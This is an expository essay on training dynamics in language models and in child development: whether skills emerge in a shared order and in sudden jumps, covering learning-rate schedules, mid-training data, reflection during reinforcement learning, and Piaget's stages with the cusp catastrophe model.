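To test the third prediction, Liu and colleagues tried to predict the learning curve of a composite task from the curves of other tasks. They gave a model prompts containing worked examples of a task and recorded its internal activity just before it answered. Averaging this activity over correctly answered prompts gives a list of numbers called a *function vector*, which represents what the model does on that task. The similarity of tasks i and j depends on the distance between their vectors:

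K(vᵢ, vⱼ) = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, distant ones have a similarity near 0, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kernel ridge regression then predicts the missing score at each training step as a weighted sum of the scores on the other tasks, with more weight on similar tasks. Suppose a new task has a similarity of 0.8 to task A and 0.2 to task B, and A and B are almost unrelated to each other. If the model scores 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B at some checkpoint, the prediction for the new task is about 0.52.

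Liu and colleagues repeated this for 26 composite tasks, leaving out one at a time. The mean R² per model was between 0.68 and 0.84, and the average error was between 0.07 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prediction was almost perfect for translating French into capitalised English, with an R² of 0.99, but much worse for translating in the other direction, at 0.51.

Here R² is a squared correlation, so it can be high for a curve that has the right shape but is too high or too low. When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, R² for the largest model rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but its average error more than doubled, from 0.10 to 0.24. Across all models, the error rose by 0.135. Composite tasks therefore share something that their components lack, and much of the accuracy depends on using other composite tasks to make the predictions.

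The method can fill in missing scores in a record of training, but it cannot forecast a new ability, because it needs prompts that the model already answers correctly and the other tasks' scores from the same training step that it predicts. Most of the curves rise over time, so their simple average might predict a missing one fairly well. Comparing the method with that average would show how much the function vectors add.

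### Absolute and relative thresholds

The agreement between models depends heavily on what counts as having learned a skill. An *absolute threshold* is the same score for every model, such as 80 per cent accuracy. A *relative threshold* is a share of each model's own best score on the task. Liu and colleagues compared four rules on 36 pairs of models:

| When a skill counts as learned | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
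|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy above 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.5 typically means agreement on about two pairs of tasks in three, compared with one in two by chance.

Liu and colleagues prefer absolute thresholds because a weak model can pass a relative one without being able to do the task. If its best score is 4 per cent, it passes the halfway mark at 2 per cent. This problem appeared in an earlier study by Chang, Tu and Bergen, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), which dated the learning of individual words in context by when the loss had fallen halfway from chance level to its lowest value. By this measure, some very improbable words seemed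 to be among the first learned. Of 122 such cases, 96 per cent never improved on chance by more than 5 per cent. Their loss reached its lowest value early and then mostly rose.

Absolute thresholds have a different fault, because when a model passes one depends on its final score as well as on when the skill develops. Suppose a model's scores on two tasks rise at constant rates over the same 400 billion tokens, one from 0 to 0.95 and the other from 0 to 0.85. They pass 0.8 after about 337 and 376 billion tokens, so the first skill appears to emerge earlier. With a relative threshold of 80 per cent of the final score, both emerge after 320 billion. If two models' final scores rank the tasks in the same order, an absolute threshold will therefore tend to show both models acquiring the skills in the same order, even if each develops all its skills at the same time.

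The choice of threshold also changes how much the training data seem to matter. Amber and Crystal are the same size and come from the same project, but they were trained on very different data mixtures. Their correlation is 0.91 with the absolute threshold of 50 per cent and 0.49 with the relative threshold of half each model's best score. With the relative threshold, Amber's mean correlation with the three Pythia models is 0.74, while Crystal's is 0.38. Crystal's larger share of code might explain the gap, but so might differences in the models' final performance. Applying the relative threshold only to tasks that every model eventually does well would remove the meaningless early passes and much of the effect of final ability. Until someone does this, the first premise has good support for difficulty but only moderate support for timing.

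### From single words to longer sequences

Models' predictions also give evidence for a shared order, without the need to choose a score at which a skill counts as learned. The simplest predictor of the next word uses only how often each word occurs in the training text. An *n-gram* predictor also uses the n − 1 preceding words, so a 5-gram predictor estimates how likely "mat" is after "sat on the red". During training, language models seem to imitate these predictors in order from shortest to longest.

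Chang and colleagues followed this process in five training runs of a model with 124 million weights. Each run used the same 5.1 billion tokens of web text, but with different initial weights and the data in a different order. After 100 steps, nearly every token the models produced was "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000 they were repeating short phrases such as "of the first". At around that point their predictions were most similar to single-word frequencies. They later became most similar to 2-grams, then 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams.

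Chang and colleagues recorded the loss on a million tokens in context and found that the same token's loss curve had similar peaks and dips in different runs. On average, a token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93 per cent of the other tokens' curves in that run. They argue that the particular examples seen at a given step could not have caused these changes, since each run shuffled the data differently. The model must first have reached a state that made the change possible, which suggests that some abilities depend on earlier ones.

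That reasoning rules out data order but not word frequency, which is the same in every shuffle of a corpus. More frequent words were learned earlier. Sudden rises in loss are harder to explain by exposure, because seeing a word more often should not make it harder to predict. They fit better with a change in how the model predicts words in general, such as a move from using single-word frequencies to using longer sequences.

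Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended the comparison to more than 1,400 checkpoints. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, including the *PolyPythias* seeds, and two sizes of GPT-2 trained on another corpus, OpenWebText. They also trained 18 small models using the transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Mamba and RWKV keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

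For about 78,000 sentences that appeared in neither corpus, they compared the probability that each checkpoint gave to one word with three simple predictors: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning was to the preceding words. A regression estimated the separate weight of each. It revealed three phases:

1. The weight on word frequency rises steeply from about zero, while the weight on the 5-gram stays flat or dips.
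2. The weight on frequency falls and the weight on the 5-gram rises.
3. The weights change more slowly and begin to settle.

All the models went through these phases, though at different times. When word frequency had its strongest influence, the three predictors together accounted for 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. They later accounted for less, particularly in the largest models, which by then used information the predictors lack. Smaller models continued to rely more on word frequency.

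Agreement is especially close between architectures, with the predictions of the transformer, Mamba and RWKV models correlating at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards. This is strong evidence that the early phases do not require attention, which Mamba and RWKV do not use. However, the comparison covers only about 2 billion tokens of training and models with up to 169 million weights, so it cannot show whether these architectures would later acquire reasoning skills in the same order.

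### A shared order without jumps

If models acquired skills in exactly the same order, that would not show that the skills arrive suddenly. Every model's scores on ten tasks could rise gradually, each starting a little after the last, and the rank correlation between models could still be 1. Chang and colleagues cite work by Evanson and colleagues in which models acquired grammatical abilities in similar orders, yet performance on most of them improved from the start of training. The abilities developed in parallel but reached a given level at different times.

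Liu and colleagues' checkpoints are also too far apart to reveal most early jumps. The researchers report gaps of roughly 20 billion tokens, though 20 evenly spaced checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Induction heads usually form within the first few billion tokens, so copying could develop entirely within the first gap.

Models of different sizes can have differently shaped learning curves on the same test, even when they are trained on the same data. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, sorted learning curves for the 67 grammar tests in BLiMP by shape. In the Pythia model with 14 million weights, 47.8 per cent were classified as S-shaped, with a flat start, a rapid rise and a flat end. In the models with 160 million weights or more, none were, and over half rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The larger models may also have had a flat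 start, but one that ended before the first checkpoints.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß also found that more than a fifth of the Pythia curves fell back, swung up and down or otherwise never settled at a good score. An emergence time records only when a model first reaches a passing score, so it doesn't distinguish skills that the model keeps from skills that it later loses.

### Could similar text explain the agreement?

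The second premise requires the models to have learned from different data, and in some respects they did. The correlations at an 80 per cent threshold suggest that the choice of corpus matters less than model size. The four models with 7 billion weights have a mean correlation of 0.89, although they learned from different data mixtures. The four Pythia models, which share one corpus but range from 410 million to 12 billion weights, have a mean correlation of 0.82.

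But different corpora can have much the same statistics. All these models learned largely from English text, much of it from the web, where the same words are common in every collection and "children" appears far more often than "CHILDREN". When Michaelov and colleagues replaced the n-gram counts from a model's own corpus with counts from the other one, their results barely changed, so the two corpora were nearly interchangeable for the property that defined the phases. In their comparison of architectures, the three kinds of model were trained on identical sequences at identical steps, which isolates the effect of architecture but leaves the data as a possible common cause.

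The models' developers also shuffled the pretraining text and used broadly similar learning-rate curves, so the agreement between models is a weaker test of whether the order is built in than the runs on deliberately reordered data.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive factor. This is plausible because a learner needs far less text to estimate how common a word is than to estimate what follows a particular run of four words, so any efficient learner would probably learn word frequencies first. If so, the order depends on both the task and a property of language, and the third premise, that it depends on the learning process alone, does not follow.

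An experiment could separate these causes by changing the statistics of the text while keeping the architecture and schedule fixed. In one corpus, translations between French and English would be common and plural nouns rare, and in another the proportions would be reversed. If exposure sets the order, the order of the two skills should reverse too. If the order stays the same over a wide range of proportions, frequency is not the cause. To test whether one skill depends on another, the experiment could make a composite skill more common than its component, for instance by printing most plurals in capitals. If a model still learned ordinary plurals first, that would be good evidence that the composite depends on them. Each corpus would need several seeds, closely spaced checkpoints and both kinds of threshold.

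The n-gram phases can be tested more simply with an invented language in which every word is equally common but some words often follow others. If the phases come from the statistics of the text, a model trained on this language should skip the word-frequency phase and begin by learning pairs of words.

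## Jumps produced by changes in the training schedule

When a jump follows a planned change in the learning rate, the training text or the objective, the timing suggests that the change triggered it. However, the model may have learned most of the measured ability before the change.

### Why loss drops when the learning rate falls

Under the warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls quickly near the end. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and steeply once the learning rate starts to drop. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) describes a small language model whose loss changed very little between about step 20,000 and step 68,461, while the learning rate stayed at its peak. Someone watching the run mistook this plateau for a stall.

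*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the drop by comparing the loss to a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along the bottom. Each batch is a random sample of text, so each step pushes the weights partly in a random direction. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the valley's sides as they drift downstream, while at a low rate they stay close to the river but travel along it more slowly.

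In a simplified form, the loss has two parts:

L ≈ R(s) + c·η

Here s is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, R(s) is the height of the river at distance s, η is the current learning rate, and c depends on the gradient noise and the number of steep directions. Wen and colleagues proved a version of this formula for a straight river.

Suppose that, at the full learning rate, bouncing adds 0.20 nats to the loss and movement along the river lowers it by 0.01 nats per 1,000 steps. Over the next 5,000 steps, a run that stays at the full rate improves by 0.05 nats. A run that lowers the rate steadily to zero improves by 0.225 nats. It gains 0.20 by removing the bouncing and 0.025 by travelling half as far along the river. Nearly 90 per cent of its sudden gain therefore comes from earlier progress that the bouncing had hidden. The run at the full rate has a higher loss but has moved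 further along the river.

### Earlier learning or new learning

To test this picture, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights at a constant learning rate. They took two checkpoints 5 billion tokens apart and computed the loss along the straight line between them. The loss fell and then rose, as it would if the checkpoints lay on opposite slopes of a valley. When they instead lowered the learning rate over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the first checkpoint to the second.

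Averaging the weights from many steps also cancels the bouncing. Wen and colleagues cite Defazio and colleagues, who found that a run with a constant learning rate and a suitable form of averaging outperformed one with a cosine schedule. *WSM* (2025) proposes merging checkpoints instead of decaying the learning rate. If averaging can replace the decay, much of the improvement must already be present in the weights before the rate falls.

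The suddenness also disappears under other schedules. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 100 million weights on a trillion tokens under cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay schedules. Under warmup-stable-decay, the loss was higher while the learning rate was constant and then dropped rapidly, but all three runs finished with nearly the same loss and similar test scores.

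The size of the drop in loss is also a poor guide to what a model has learned. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) trained models at four peak learning rates for 300 billion tokens, then lowered each rate to zero over another 50 billion. The runs with higher rates had a higher loss before the decay and a larger drop during it. All four ended at about the same loss, though it was slightly higher for the run with the lowest rate.

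The model does learn something new during the decay phase. After a decay, developers who want to train further can return to the checkpoint before it, or raise the learning rate again and continue from the checkpoint after it. Wen and colleagues compared the two methods with equal total compute, in models with 100 million to 1.2 billion weights. Continuing from the later checkpoint usually gave a slightly lower loss, which suggests that the model made some progress along the river during the decay.

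A falling learning rate may also help with some predictions more than others. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented sentences that each named a resident of a city. In some cities nearly everyone had the same name, and in others the names varied widely. The falling rate helped most with cities where names varied, which require the model to learn accurate probabilities. It did slightly worse than a constant rate on cities where the name was predictable. A sudden drop in average loss therefore does not necessarily mean the model has learned more facts.

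### New text in mid-training

Test scores can jump much further when the text changes as well. Walsh and colleagues report these scores for OLMo 2, in per cent, before and after mid-training:

| Weights | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (maths word problems) | DROP (reading) | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 26.9 → 44.3 | 3.3 → 43.8 | 25.1 → 34.0 | 67.5 → 69.5 |
| 7 billion | 59.8 → 63.7 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 81.3 → 83.8 |
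| 13 billion | 63.4 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 84.8 → 86.4 |
| 32 billion | 72.9 → 74.9 | 56.2 → 78.8 | 57.2 → 74.3 | 84.2 → 89.7 |

The final 7-billion-weight model is an average of three mid-training runs of 50 billion tokens each. Each run is about 1.3 per cent as long as the pretraining before it, so the gain in mathematics has a sharpness of at most about 0.013.

Filtered web pages made up 47 per cent of the text in these runs, mathematics 21 per cent and examples of instructions with answers 17 per cent. The rest was mainly encyclopedia articles, academic papers and web forum questions with answers. The mathematics included the GSM8K training questions, almost 8,000 copies of such questions with the numbers changed, and about 6.5 billion tokens of synthetic problems in the same style. The new text therefore closely resembled the test that showed the largest jump. Part of that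 jump may be the practice effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found when they trained older models on similar tasks.

Smaller experiments show that such a jump can take very little text. Walsh and colleagues started from the pretrained model with 7 billion weights, which solved 28.5 per cent of a sample of 200 GSM8K questions. They trained it on 576 million more tokens, about a third of them mathematics, and it then solved 63.5 per cent. The added tokens amounted to roughly one seven-thousandth of its earlier training.

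The form of the text mattered as much as its subject. The score fell to 25 per cent when the solutions to the synthetic problems were written as program code, but rose to 65.5 per cent when another model had rewritten them in ordinary language. The learning rate fell in both runs, so this alone cannot explain the gain. The run with code used half as many tokens, but that is unlikely to explain its lower score, since 576 million tokens of other material had been enough for a gain.

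Olmo 3 shows a similar pattern. Ettinger and colleagues report that the average mathematics score of the model with 7 billion weights rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during mid-training, and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9. After the next phase, which used long documents, the finished model scored 54.7 and 30.7. The researchers kept question-and-answer data out of pretraining, partly because there was too little of it and partly because it has an outsized effect on test scores. The jump in mid-training is partly a result of adding this data later.

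Late training can raise some test scores and lower others. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports scores for a model with 72 billion weights before and after a final training phase of 14.2 billion tokens. The MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1 per cent, but scores on four of the other six tests fell by up to 0.8 points.

### Four branches from one checkpoint

The text and the learning rate usually change together. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes better data in the decay phase as a key characteristic of the warmup-stable-decay schedule. An experimenter can separate the two effects by training four copies of one checkpoint on the same number of tokens, one for each combination of old or new text and constant or falling learning rate.

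| Old text, constant rate | Old text, falling rate | New text, constant rate | New text, falling rate | What this would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | Jump | No jump | Jump | The falling rate is enough |
| No jump | No jump | Jump | Jump | The new text is enough |
| No jump | No jump | No jump | Jump | The jump needs both changes |
| No jump | Jump | Jump | Jump | Either change is enough |
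| Jump | Jump | Jump | Jump | The jump needs neither change |

Real scores will rarely fit one row exactly, so the experimenter can also calculate how much the two changes together add beyond their separate effects. Suppose the four branches, in the order of the columns, score 30, 34, 40 and 60. The falling rate alone adds 4 points and the new text alone adds 10, but together they add 30. The 16 points beyond the sum of the separate effects come from the combination, and there is no correct way to divide them between the two causes.

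If the branch with new text and a constant learning rate scores low, the model may still have learned the skill, because fluctuations in its weights could be lowering the score. The experimenter can check this by averaging the weights of several checkpoints from that branch. If the averaged model scores as well as the branch with a falling rate, the model had already learned the skill at the constant rate, and the decay would only have revealed it.

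The starting checkpoint should come from before any decay. By the time Walsh and colleagues began mid-training the 7-billion-parameter model, its cosine schedule had already lowered the learning rate to about 19 per cent of the peak. Much of the bouncing had probably stopped by then, so a branch from that checkpoint would understate the effect of a falling rate.

### What published branches show

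The closest published experiments leave out some of the four branches. Walsh and colleagues trained several copies of that model on 50 billion tokens each, with different text but a falling rate every time:

| Text in the branch | Average on multiple-choice tests | MMLU | 200 GSM8K questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting checkpoint) | 69.6 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| The original pretraining mixture | 74.0 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
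| Better web pages, with code and reference text | 75.2 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web pages and reference text, with more mathematics | 75.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| The same, with instruction data | 75.7 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

About 70 per cent of the largest gain on the multiple-choice tests appeared without any new kind of text, but the gain in mathematics appeared only with new text. The rise from 27 to 52 is far too large to be sampling error, since the standard error for 200 questions is about 3.5 points. However, no run used the new text at a constant learning rate, so these results cannot show whether the mathematics gain also needed the falling rate.

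Li and colleagues trained models under either a cosine or a warmup-stable-decay learning-rate schedule, with or without a larger share of curated text in the last 10 per cent of training. The models did not start from a shared checkpoint. Warmup-stable-decay with the extra curated text gave the best average score. Under the cosine schedule, the extra curated text slightly lowered the score, perhaps because the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt. The experiment shows that the effect of the extra curated text depends on the schedule. It does not show the effect at a constant learning rate, because both schedules lower the rate.

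They also ran two branches of 50,000 steps each from one checkpoint trained at a constant learning rate. Both branches used a falling learning rate and more curated text, and one also included 7 per cent instruction data. MMLU rose sharply in both, to 43.8 per cent without the instruction data and 51.2 per cent with it. GSM8K scores were 12.8 per cent without it and 28.9 per cent with it. But the instruction data lowered the HellaSwag score from 63.2 to 57.8.

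Other experiments confirm that the two changes interact. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024), models did best when training switched to new text as the learning rate reached a fifth of its maximum. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines training that repeats a limited supply of high-quality text. The earlier the learning rate began to fall, the fewer times the text could be repeated before the model's loss on unseen text rose, and a constant rate allowed the most repetitions. The paper suggests that a low rate lets a model fit individual examples more closely and so memorise them.

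### A jump without a planned change

Li and colleagues also recorded a jump in the middle of the constant phase. Over the first trillion tokens, their model with 1.9 billion weights scored about 26 per cent on MMLU and 27 per cent on C-Eval, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Over the next 200 billion tokens, the scores rose to about 33 and 36 per cent, although neither the learning rate nor the data mixture had changed.

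They have no explanation for the gain. It resembles a result from Du and colleagues, whose models began to improve on the same two tests only after their loss fell below a certain level. The model may also have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, which would raise both scores at once. Testing it on the same questions in another format would help separate these possibilities. Someone who compared only the early checkpoints with the finished model might have credited the whole gain to the decay phase.

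### The "aha moment" in reinforcement learning

The best-known claim of a jump during reinforcement learning concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. The answers grew longer and the scores rose, and DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" when the model began to reconsider what it had written, often with words such as "wait".

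*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already produced a fair number of such reflections on 500 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning, although reflection had looked like a new ability. R1-Zero produced them more often, but its answers with reflections were not necessarily more accurate. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found reflection in about 0.6 per cent of another pretrained model's answers.

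A behaviour can be present from the start and still seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model reflects with probability p, and reflection raises its chance of a correct answer by Δ. If a single number z controls the behaviour, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then following the gradient of the average reward gives

dp/dt = Δ · p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, the model rarely reflects, so it rarely receives the reward that would make it reflect more. Starting from 0.6 per cent, p takes about eight times as long to reach one half as from 6 per cent. The sharpness of the rise is about 0.15 when p starts at 0.6 per cent and 1.1 when it starts at 6 per cent, so a rarer behaviour produces a more sudden jump under the same learning rule. Real training adjusts many weights and usually rescales the rewards, which could shorten the wait.

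The increase is not always sudden. *SRPO* (2025) reports that reflection, correction and backtracking gradually became more common during reinforcement learning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compares training from many open base models and finds that patterns differ between them. One would expect this if the starting frequency of a behaviour affects how it increases.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks the word "wait" through the pretraining and mid-training branches of one base model, and through reinforcement learning on base models with and without the word. It argues that reasoning models inherit the word from earlier training. It also cites a report by Tang and colleagues that self-checking emerged during reinforcement learning in a model with about a trillion weights, but notes that they did not give the word's frequency in the base model. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether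 the behaviour was new or was already present but rare.

### How earlier training limits reinforcement learning

To measure how much reinforcement learning adds, researchers need to vary the earlier training and keep the later stage fixed. Showing that a behaviour existed beforehand is not enough. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) does this in a controlled setting. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning outperformed reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on hard tasks unlike those in training. Models also needed some exposure to rare contexts in pretraining before they could apply their reasoning in those contexts.

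*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) cites two related studies in which mid-training on reasoning examples improved results after later training, including reinforcement learning, but cautions that one of them used small datasets and narrow tasks. Together with the controlled experiment, these studies are fair evidence that the data a model has already seen affect how much reinforcement learning can add. They do not rule out that reinforcement learning can produce something new.

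The length of pretraining may matter as well as its content. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) branches from several checkpoints of a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, trained at a constant learning rate. Each branch goes through the same decay phase, then trains on worked mathematics solutions and finally undergoes reinforcement learning. Because the decay is the same, differences in bouncing should not distort the comparison between shorter and longer pretraining.

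In OLMo 2, reinforcement learning brought a smaller gain in mathematics than mid-training. The GSM8K score of the model with 7 billion weights was 67.5 per cent after mid-training, 74.6 after training on example answers, 82.6 after training on preferred answers and 85.1 after reinforcement learning. For the model with 1 billion weights, reinforcement learning raised the score from 59.0 to 68.3. The tests at later stages used a chat format, so the scores of 67.5 and 74.6 are only roughly comparable. The late gains were smaller partly because there was little room left for improvement.

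### Schedules and checkpoints of closed models

Outside researchers cannot run these tests on the leading closed models, whose developers do not appear to have published intermediate checkpoints or complete learning-rate and data schedules. Walsh and colleagues could not even find out how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o mini. The final weights alone are not enough for these tests either. The developers of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight family, disclosed only that its models had trained on at most 18 trillion tokens.

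The missing branches are more practical to run on open models. Walsh and colleagues released thousands of OLMo 2 checkpoints with the training data, code and logs. Li and colleagues released the checkpoint from just before their decay phase. All four branches could start from that checkpoint, although an outside team would need a close substitute for the original training text.

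## What a developmental stage is, and whether simple networks have them

Developmental psychologists argued about built-in stages long before language models existed, and some trained small networks to help settle the question. They usually define a *developmental stage* as a period of qualitatively uniform behaviour, separated from the next stage by a reorganisation, with learners reaching the stages in a fixed order.

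### Piaget's claims

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided childhood into four stages. StatPearls (2025), a medical reference work, gives the usual ages. In the sensorimotor stage, up to age 2, infants learn that hidden objects still exist. In the pre-operational stage, from 2 to 7, children use words and symbols. In the concrete operational stage, from 7 to 11, they reason logically about concrete things. In the formal operational stage, from about 12, they reason logically about abstract ideas.

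Much of the evidence concerns *conservation*, the understanding that an amount stays the same when its shape changes. McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, describe a standard test. A three-year-old sees two identical glasses holding the same amount of water. When someone pours the water from one into a wider glass, the child says the wider glass holds less. Older children say the amount has not changed.

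Piaget's theory combines four claims:

1. All children pass through the stages in the same order.
2. The stages differ in kind, so an older child thinks differently and does not just know more.
3. One underlying structure governs a child's thinking within a stage, so related abilities should change together.
4. The move to the next stage is a fairly abrupt reorganisation.

Some of these claims can be true of a learner while others are false. Language models, for example, learn word frequencies and then longer sequences in a fixed order, but the change is gradual.

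### Uneven mastery and overlapping strategies

The evidence goes against the third claim. StatPearls notes that a child may master conservation in one task and not in another. The American psychologist Robert Siegler tested children on several tasks that all require combining two quantities, such as height and width. McClelland and Jenkins report that the correlation between tasks was low. The same child could use a simple rule on one task, a more advanced rule on the second and the fully correct rule on the third. If a single structure governed all these tasks, the child should have used similar rules throughout.

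Siegler later questioned the fourth claim too. In his "overlapping waves" account, a child has several strategies at once, and the probability of choosing each one changes gradually. Suppose a child uses an old strategy for 90% of answers at age 6 and 10% at age 8. The child's score rises slowly over those two years, although each answer follows one strategy or the other. A gradual rise in scores therefore does not rule out distinct strategies, and researchers have to examine individual answers to find them.

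### The cusp model

By the 1990s, psychologists had many ways to look for stages but no agreed test of whether a change was discontinuous. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise cognitive development*, took a set of criteria from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth changes in causes can produce sudden changes in behaviour. They explain the equation in a later chapter, *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995):

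V(X; a, b) = ¼X⁴ − ½aX² − bX

X is the behaviour, for example a child's conservation score measured from a neutral midpoint. a and b are the *control variables*, the causes that change smoothly. V resembles the height of a landscape, and the behaviour settles at the bottom of a valley. The slope is zero there, which gives

X³ − aX − b = 0

The normal variable, b, tilts the landscape towards low or high scores. The splitting variable, a, determines whether the landscape can have two valleys. It has two whenever 27b² is less than 4a³.

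If a is 3, for example, there are two valleys as long as b lies between −2 and 2. The table shows where the behaviour settles as b rises from −3 to 3 and then falls back, if it stays in its valley until that valley disappears:

| b | X while b rises (a = 3) | X while b falls (a = 3) | X in either direction (a = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 | −0.82 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 | −0.32 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
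| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.82 |

When a is 3, the behaviour changes little until b rises past 2, then jumps from −1 to 2. As b falls again, the behaviour stays high until b passes −2. When a is −3, the behaviour rises and falls smoothly with b along a single path.

An S-shaped learning curve can also be very steep, but each setting of its causes gives only one value of X. In the cusp model, two learners with the same a and b can have different values of X, depending on their earlier states.

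For conservation, van der Maas and Molenaar propose two conflicting causes, the child's cognitive capacity and how misleading the task looks. Roughly, b is capacity minus misleadingness, and a grows with both. When both causes are low, the child guesses. When misleadingness is high and capacity is low, the child consistently picks the taller column of liquid and so scores below chance. When both are high, the child could be in either valley, and a small change in one cause can trigger the jump. They call this choice of causes preliminary, and they had no direct evidence for the role of capacity.

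### Eight flags

The cusp model predicts eight observable signs of a true discontinuity, the *catastrophe flags*. Each one suggests a test:

| Flag | What the model predicts | A possible test with children |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | A child's score moves from low to high with almost nothing in between | Test each child every few days, and compare a step with a smooth curve |
| Bimodality | Scores fall into two groups | Plot the scores of many children on the same test |
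| Inaccessibility | Scores between the groups are rare | Check whether the gap is emptier than two overlapping groups would leave it |
| Hysteresis | The jump up and the jump back occur at different settings | Make a misleading cue gradually stronger, then gradually weaker, and record where the answers change |
| Divergence | Children who start out alike separate into two groups as the splitting variable increases | Increase that variable and check whether the two groups move apart |
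| Anomalous variance | Answers become more variable near the transition | Repeat the same questions and count inconsistent answers and rare strategies |
| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance has a large effect near the transition | Suggest a wrong answer, and see which children change their minds |
| Critical slowing down | Behaviour takes longer to settle after a disturbance | Count how many questions it takes before a child's answers are stable again |

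Van der Maas and Molenaar treat an apparent jump and two groups of scores as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a discontinuity, because a steep but continuous rise can also produce both. The same caution applies to two-peaked scores across the seeds of a neural network. They consider the other flags much harder to explain without a discontinuity, and a combination of all eight the most convincing evidence. Hysteresis and divergence are also the most difficult to test, because the experimenter has to know the control variables and be able to change them.

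### Searching for jumps in conservation

Van der Maas and Molenaar looked for three of the flags with a computer test of conservation, which they gave to 101 children aged 6 to 10 in 11 sessions over seven months. Of these children, 31 used both a conserving and a non-conserving strategy. The scores of 24 of them rose sharply between two sessions about three weeks apart. That is less than 1 per cent of a seven-year-old's life, so the change was fast compared with the learning before it.

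The researchers aligned the 24 records at each child's rise and fitted a model combining a step and a straight line. The model explained 88 per cent of the variation, and the line contributed almost nothing. But this comparison favours the step, because the analysis included only children with a sharp rise and aligned their rises. Van der Maas and Molenaar accept that rapid continuous improvement could have produced the same records. Their best single case is a child who went from consistently wrong to consistently right answers during a pause of about 30 seconds in one session.

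The evidence for anomalous variance came from children who answered "equal" to every question, even when the amounts differed. The children in transition made up less than a third of the sample but accounted for 15 of the 27 uses of this strategy. Seven of them used it just before they mastered conservation, perhaps because they had discovered that pouring preserves an amount and applied the idea too widely.

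To test for hysteresis, van der Maas and Molenaar rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10, 20, 40 and then 80 centimetres long, and shortened it again in the same steps. At each length, the child said whether the sausage weighed the same as another ball. Of 65 children, 43 were right every time. Only 11 records showed hysteresis or a single jump, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

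### The balance scale and Siegler's rules

Researchers brought networks into the dispute with another task from Piaget's laboratory. A child sees a balance scale with weights on pegs at various distances from its centre. A pin holds the scale still, and the child predicts which side would go down if the pin were removed. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results.

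Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules. Under Rule I, they consider only weight. Under Rule II, they also consider distance, but only when the weights are equal. Under Rule III, they consider both every time and guess when the two conflict. Under Rule IV, they multiply. His six types of problem distinguish the rules. In the table, "4 at 2" means four weights on the second peg:

| Type of problem | Example (left; right) | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
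|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2; 3 at 2 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Weight | 4 at 2; 2 at 2 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Distance | 3 at 4; 3 at 2 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Conflict, heavier side falls | 5 at 2; 2 at 3 | Right | Right | Guess | Right |
| Conflict, more distant side falls | 3 at 1; 2 at 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Guess | Right |
| Conflict, scale balances | 4 at 1; 2 at 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Guess | Right |

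A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III understands more but gets worse at one type of problem, going from a perfect score to about one in three correct. The total score alone would therefore be a poor guide to the child's stage.

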